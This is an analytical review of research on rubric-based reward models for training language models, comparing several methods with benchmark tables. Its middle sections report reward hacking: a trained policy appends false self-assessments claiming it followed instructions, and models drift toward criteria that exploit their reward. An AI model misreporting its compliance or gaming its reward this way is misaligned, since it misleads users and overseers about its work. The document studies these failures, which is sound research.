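ReVeR's whole lead comes from the instruction-following sets, and Rubric-ARM is ahead on the other seven. A likely reason is that ReVeR's judge runs programs. TIR-Judge, an earlier judge that also runs code, scored 83.0% on pairs built from the benchmark IFEval, compared with 83.3% for the best version of ReVeR and 70.8% for Rubric-ARM. Liu and Wang don't report testing ReVeR's judge with contrastive rubrics, which would separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the judge. The base models differ too. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a generator writes better standards when it can't see the responses.

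### Better at recovering labels, further from the experts

Liu and Wang also measured rubric fidelity directly. Experts wrote RubricBench's rubrics from the instruction, which makes them a natural reference for ReVeR's. For 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts, a model judged whether each generated criterion meant the same as an expert one. In the table, recall is the share of expert criteria that a rubric covers, and precision is the share of the rubric's criteria that match an expert's. Accuracy is the share of preference pairs for the same prompts that the reward model got right.

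| % | Chat: recall | Chat: precision | Chat: accuracy | Instructions: recall | Instructions: precision | Instructions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 28.9 | 20.3 | 47.7 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 53.7 |
| Rubric-ARM | 25.3 | 24.2 | 49.6 | 41.0 | 31.9 | 50.4 |
| ReVeR, distilled generator | 31.1 | 37.5 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 61.0 |
| ReVeR, generator trained further | 27.4 | 29.3 | 52.3 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 62.1 |

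The distilled generator's criteria were closest to the experts', mainly because it wrote fewer criteria that no expert had written. It still missed more than two thirds of the expert criteria on chat prompts. The worked examples in its prompt use RubricBench instructions. Liu and Wang left those instructions out of the test, but the examples may have made its rubrics more similar in style to the benchmark's.

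They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning on 7,118 preference pairs, keeping the judge fixed. A rubric received a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored strictly higher and 0 otherwise. Accuracy over the eleven sets rose by one point, but agreement with the experts fell on every measure.

Hard rules fell from 48.2% to 37.8% of the criteria on chat prompts and from 66.1% to 52.5% on instruction-following prompts. The expert criteria that dropped out included explicit demands, such as writing entirely in Spanish or following the rhyme scheme of a limerick. The new principles described general qualities. On chat prompts, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, while the share containing "explicitly" fell from 4.8% to 1.6%. The criteria also shared fewer words with the instruction, and the reasoning before each rubric became less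 than half as long.

Ties help to explain the change. On 41% to 42% of the benchmark pairs, both responses met the same number of hard rules, so a rubric with only hard rules gets no reward. If the rubric also includes a principle, the graded scores nearly always break the tie, and they favoured the preferred response 58% to 59% of the time. Adding almost any principle would therefore raise the expected reward on those pairs from 0 to nearly 0.6. A hard rule that both responses meet doesn't affect the reward, so the generator can drop it without penalty. Liu and Wang criticise this bias in contrastive rubrics. Here it comes from the reward, even though the generator never reads a response.

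On the instruction-following prompts, ties fell from 4.1% to 1.4% of pairs. But when principles decided a pair, the trained model was right only 46.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% when hard rules decided. The 46.5% is based on about 50 pairs, so it is indistinguishable from chance. The gain from fewer ties and the loss from weaker criteria roughly cancelled out.

Part of the measured loss may come from the matching model. For the prompt "how to drink water", one expert criterion is a clear step-by-step structure. The matching model accepted the distilled generator's criterion about an organised, easy-to-follow presentation, but rejected the trained generator's criterion about being clear and organised enough to follow without specialised knowledge. However, the shift from hard rules to principles and the word counts don't depend on the matching.

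The gain in accuracy is less certain than the loss in fidelity. Liu and Wang trained each model once, and the one-point lead shrinks to 0.3 when the judge scores each response five times. In *C2*, training made rubrics less vague, perhaps because a rubric there had to improve on the judge's margin without one, a comparison that ReVeR's reward doesn't include.

Lower fidelity seems to matter most where the instructions are explicit. On the instruction-following prompts, the trained version picked the right response for 37.0% of pairs when its rubric covered none of the expert criteria and for 72.0% when it covered three. On chat prompts, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% at every level of coverage. This is only a correlation, and prompts with obvious requirements may also have easier pairs.

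The distilled generator can also reach the right verdict for a different reason than the experts'. On the savings question with the missing interest rate, the experts want the response to ask for the rate, but ReVeR's hard rule also accepts a stated assumption. The response that assumed 3% lost on the hard rules only because it miscalculated, giving about \$337,000 instead of \$291,000. With correct arithmetic, the two responses would have tied on them.

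### A policy that vouches for itself

Liu and Wang tested each reward by training a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with it. Rubric-ARM is the more accurate of the two pairwise rubric models they compared, but under GRPO it produced the worst policy. That policy's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 52.9 to 62.0, or from 53.1 to 55.6 after a correction for style. On IFEval, where programs check explicit constraints, the share of prompts with every constraint met fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

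The policy had learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those explicitly claimed compliance. The original model ended 10 responses this way and claimed compliance in one. The added text often broke the constraints. IFEval also has a looser score, which accepts a response if it passes without its first or last line or its formatting marks. The policy scored 75.4% on this measure and the original model scored 74.5%, so without the added text, the policy's answers were about as compliant as before.

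Liu and Wang's explanation is that a judge without tools can check such a claim only by reading, while a word count returned by a program stays the same whatever the response claims. Policies trained with ReVeR made at most two explicit claims. But Rubric-RM's judge has no tools either, and the policy trained with it made only one. Rubric-ARM also improved the policy when Liu and Wang used it to rank a fixed set of responses for DPO. The problem appeared only when the policy could keep adapting to Rubric-ARM, and only in one training run.

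Higher fidelity didn't consistently give a better policy. With DPO, the distilled generator led to a slightly higher average than the further-trained generator (57.9 against 57.4), but with GRPO it led to a lower one (56.6 against 57.4).

### One criterion at a time

In Chen and colleagues' method, STEP-GRM, a single model reads the prompt and both responses. It writes a list of criteria, marks which response each one favours (or a tie) and then makes a final choice. Because it sees both responses throughout, it can pick a winner first and fit its judgements on each criterion to that choice. Rewarding only the final choice doesn't discourage this.

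Their remedy is a separate model, the probe, which receives the prompt, both responses and one criterion. It doesn't see the other criteria, the reward model's verdicts or its final choice. Chen and colleagues freeze the probe before reinforcement learning, so that the two models can't adapt to each other. If the reward model's verdict matches the probe's on $a$ of its $m$ criteria, it earns

$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{a}{m}$$

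This score has the same weight as the reward for the right final choice. Suppose the model chooses Response A to the jumper question and rates it better on safety, completeness and tone. The probe scores A higher on safety, B higher on completeness, and the two equally on tone. The model then gets one third. It would have got 1 if its ratings had matched the probe's on all three, and it could still have chosen A by giving safety the most weight.

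The model writes its own criteria, however, so it could score well with easy ones that don't matter. Chen and colleagues therefore add guidance from reference rubrics. After the model has written an evaluation, they compute how much more likely each of its tokens (words or parts of words) would have been with a reference rubric in the prompt. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference in log-probability for token $t$, the token gets the weight

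$$g_t = \sigma(5\Delta_t)$$

A token whose probability doubles gets a weight of 0.97, and one whose probability halves gets 0.03. Training makes the model more likely to produce the heavily weighted tokens when it isn't given the reference. The finished model needs neither the reference nor the probe.

The table gives results on held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their choices. Criteria match measures how well the model's criteria agree with the points the annotators made. Local accuracy is the share of matched criteria with correct verdicts.

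| HelpSteer3 (%) | Final accuracy | Criteria match | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Reward for the final choice only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Without the probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Without reference rubrics | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| Full method | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Rewarding only the final choice made the model better at choosing but worse at judging individual criteria. The full method improved both. The probe mainly raised local accuracy and the reference rubrics mainly improved the criteria, roughly as intended.

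The comparison is imperfect because models that write different criteria are scored on different sets of verdicts, and because another language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned people's comments into reference evaluations and calculated the scores. Still, the training curves show the same drift. Without the probe's reward, agreement with the probe dropped sharply while the model kept getting better at the final choice. The practical gain on two standard benchmarks was modest, with the 4-billion-parameter model averaging 79.7%, against 78.3% when trained on the final choice alone. More accurate local verdicts also don't prove that the final choice depends on them, though a reversal test would help settle the question.

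### What the probe learned from

The probe is only partly independent. Its training examples come from a much larger teacher, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which wrote criteria, verdicts and a final preference for each pair. Chen and colleagues kept an evaluation only if its final preference matched the label, then split the evaluations into single criteria. The probe never sees a final preference, but it imitates verdicts that the teacher wrote while arguing for one. If the teacher biased its verdicts towards the response it preferred, the probe will have learned that bias.

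Filtering by label can also introduce bias. In an invented example, the teacher applies three criteria and goes with the majority. On each of the first two, it favours the preferred response 80% of the time. On the third, the rejected response is truly better, and the teacher judges this correctly 80% of the time. When it gets the third criterion wrong, the majority is more likely to match the label, so the filter is more likely to keep the evaluation. Among the evaluations kept, the error rate on that criterion rises from 20% to 27%.

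Chen and colleagues found that a trained 4-billion-parameter probe scored 79.7%, against 78.9% for an untrained one with 32 billion parameters, and conclude that training for the task matters more than size. The trained probe could also have scored higher if it had only learned to recognise which response people prefer overall. The higher local accuracy against human comments suggests that it learned more. A more direct check would be to count how often the probe favours the rejected response on some criterion.

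The reference rubrics may also leak the label. The prompt for the guidance step marks each reference criterion with the response it favours, which will often reveal the winner. Some tokens may then get a high weight because they fit the known result rather than because they belong to a good evaluation. The hints in *RationalRewards* raise the same concern.

### Key points from human critiques

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, start from critiques that people wrote. Their training data has 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. The reward model writes a critique and then a choice. A second model, needed only in training, reads the prompt and both responses and lists the key points that a sound critique should cover. A verifier marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. It receives the critique without the separate final choice, although a critique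 often makes the choice obvious. For $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect give 0.67. The critique earns this credit only if the final choice is right.

If every sampled choice for a pair is wrong, the model may revise one of its attempts using the key points and their marks. The revision prompt leaves out the label to keep the model from simply switching its choice, but a key point such as "B recommends bleach, which ruins wool" would still reveal the winner. The method also accepts any revision with the right choice, even if the critique is no better, so the label is again used to select finished outputs regardless of their reasoning.

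Li and colleagues kept training the key-point model too, rewarding it when its points ranked critiques with the right choice above those with the wrong one. A similar reward made ReVeR's rubrics more general, but here it helped. With Gemma3-12B as the reward model, 17.1% of correct choices came with an unreliable critique, compared with 23.0% when the key-point model wasn't trained beyond its initial stage. A likely reason it helped is that the reward on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques also depended on points taken from those critiques, so the model had something other than the label to match. *EnGRICH* averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for rewarding only the format and the final choice.

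### Testing criteria on synthetic pairs

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) builds a rubric from a single prompt, with no labels or existing responses. To test a proposed criterion, an LLM writes a response that meets it and then edits the response to violate it. Another LLM compares the two versions. The compliant version could win just because the edit spoiled a good answer, so the method also writes the best response it can that violates the criterion, and edits that one to comply. The method keeps the criterion only if the compliant version wins both comparisons.

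Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is that the answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. Deleting the steps from an answer that meets the criterion leaves only "Answer: (C)", which is a worse answer. But an answer written without the criterion can rest on the single fact that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so the method rejects the criterion.

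Yang and colleagues also show how unreliable it is to judge a rubric by reading it. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and had LLMs pick the better version. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics' text and 91% when it compared responses written to fit each rubric. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the figures were 15% and 76%. People might do better, but anyone who audits a reward model by reading its criteria faces the same task.

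This method uses the comparing model's preferences instead of human ones. "Be accurate" would probably pass both comparisons, because an inaccurate answer is worse however well an LLM writes it. That criterion would add nothing for a judge that already checks accuracy. The method can remove unnecessary criteria, but it doesn't test whether the remaining ones change a judge's decisions.

### What masking costs

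A generator that never sees the responses can't write a criterion that only the responses would suggest. Someone who reads a request for a 200-word product description is unlikely to add the rule "don't end by declaring that the text has 200 words". The rule became useful only when a policy started doing this. In the GRPO experiments, Liu and Wang generated one rubric per prompt before training began, so the rubrics couldn't be adjusted for habits the policy developed during training. The judge's ability to count seems to have protected ReVeR from this particular habit.

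The comparison with expert rubrics can't measure this drawback because RubricBench's experts also worked from the instruction, so their lists probably lack the same kind of criterion. If a contrastive generator learned a useful rule from real failures, that rule might even count as an error in the comparison. In a better test, experts would add criteria after reading the responses, then check whether those additions improve verdicts on fresh responses to the same prompt. This check would screen out criteria that copy details from the winning response.

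*PaperGym* (August 2026) treats a criterion as leaked if it can be inferred from the question, whereas Liu and Wang require every criterion to be inferable from the question. They differ because their rubrics serve different purposes. Suppose a question asks what a clinical trial found. "The answer reports the size of the effect" follows from the question and is a fair standard for any response. But it is nearly worthless for testing whether a model knows or can find the result, because a model can satisfy it with an invented number. "The answer says that deaths fell by a fifth" does test this, as long as the question doesn't reveal the figure. That criterion would break ReVeR's ban on including the correct answer in a rubric.
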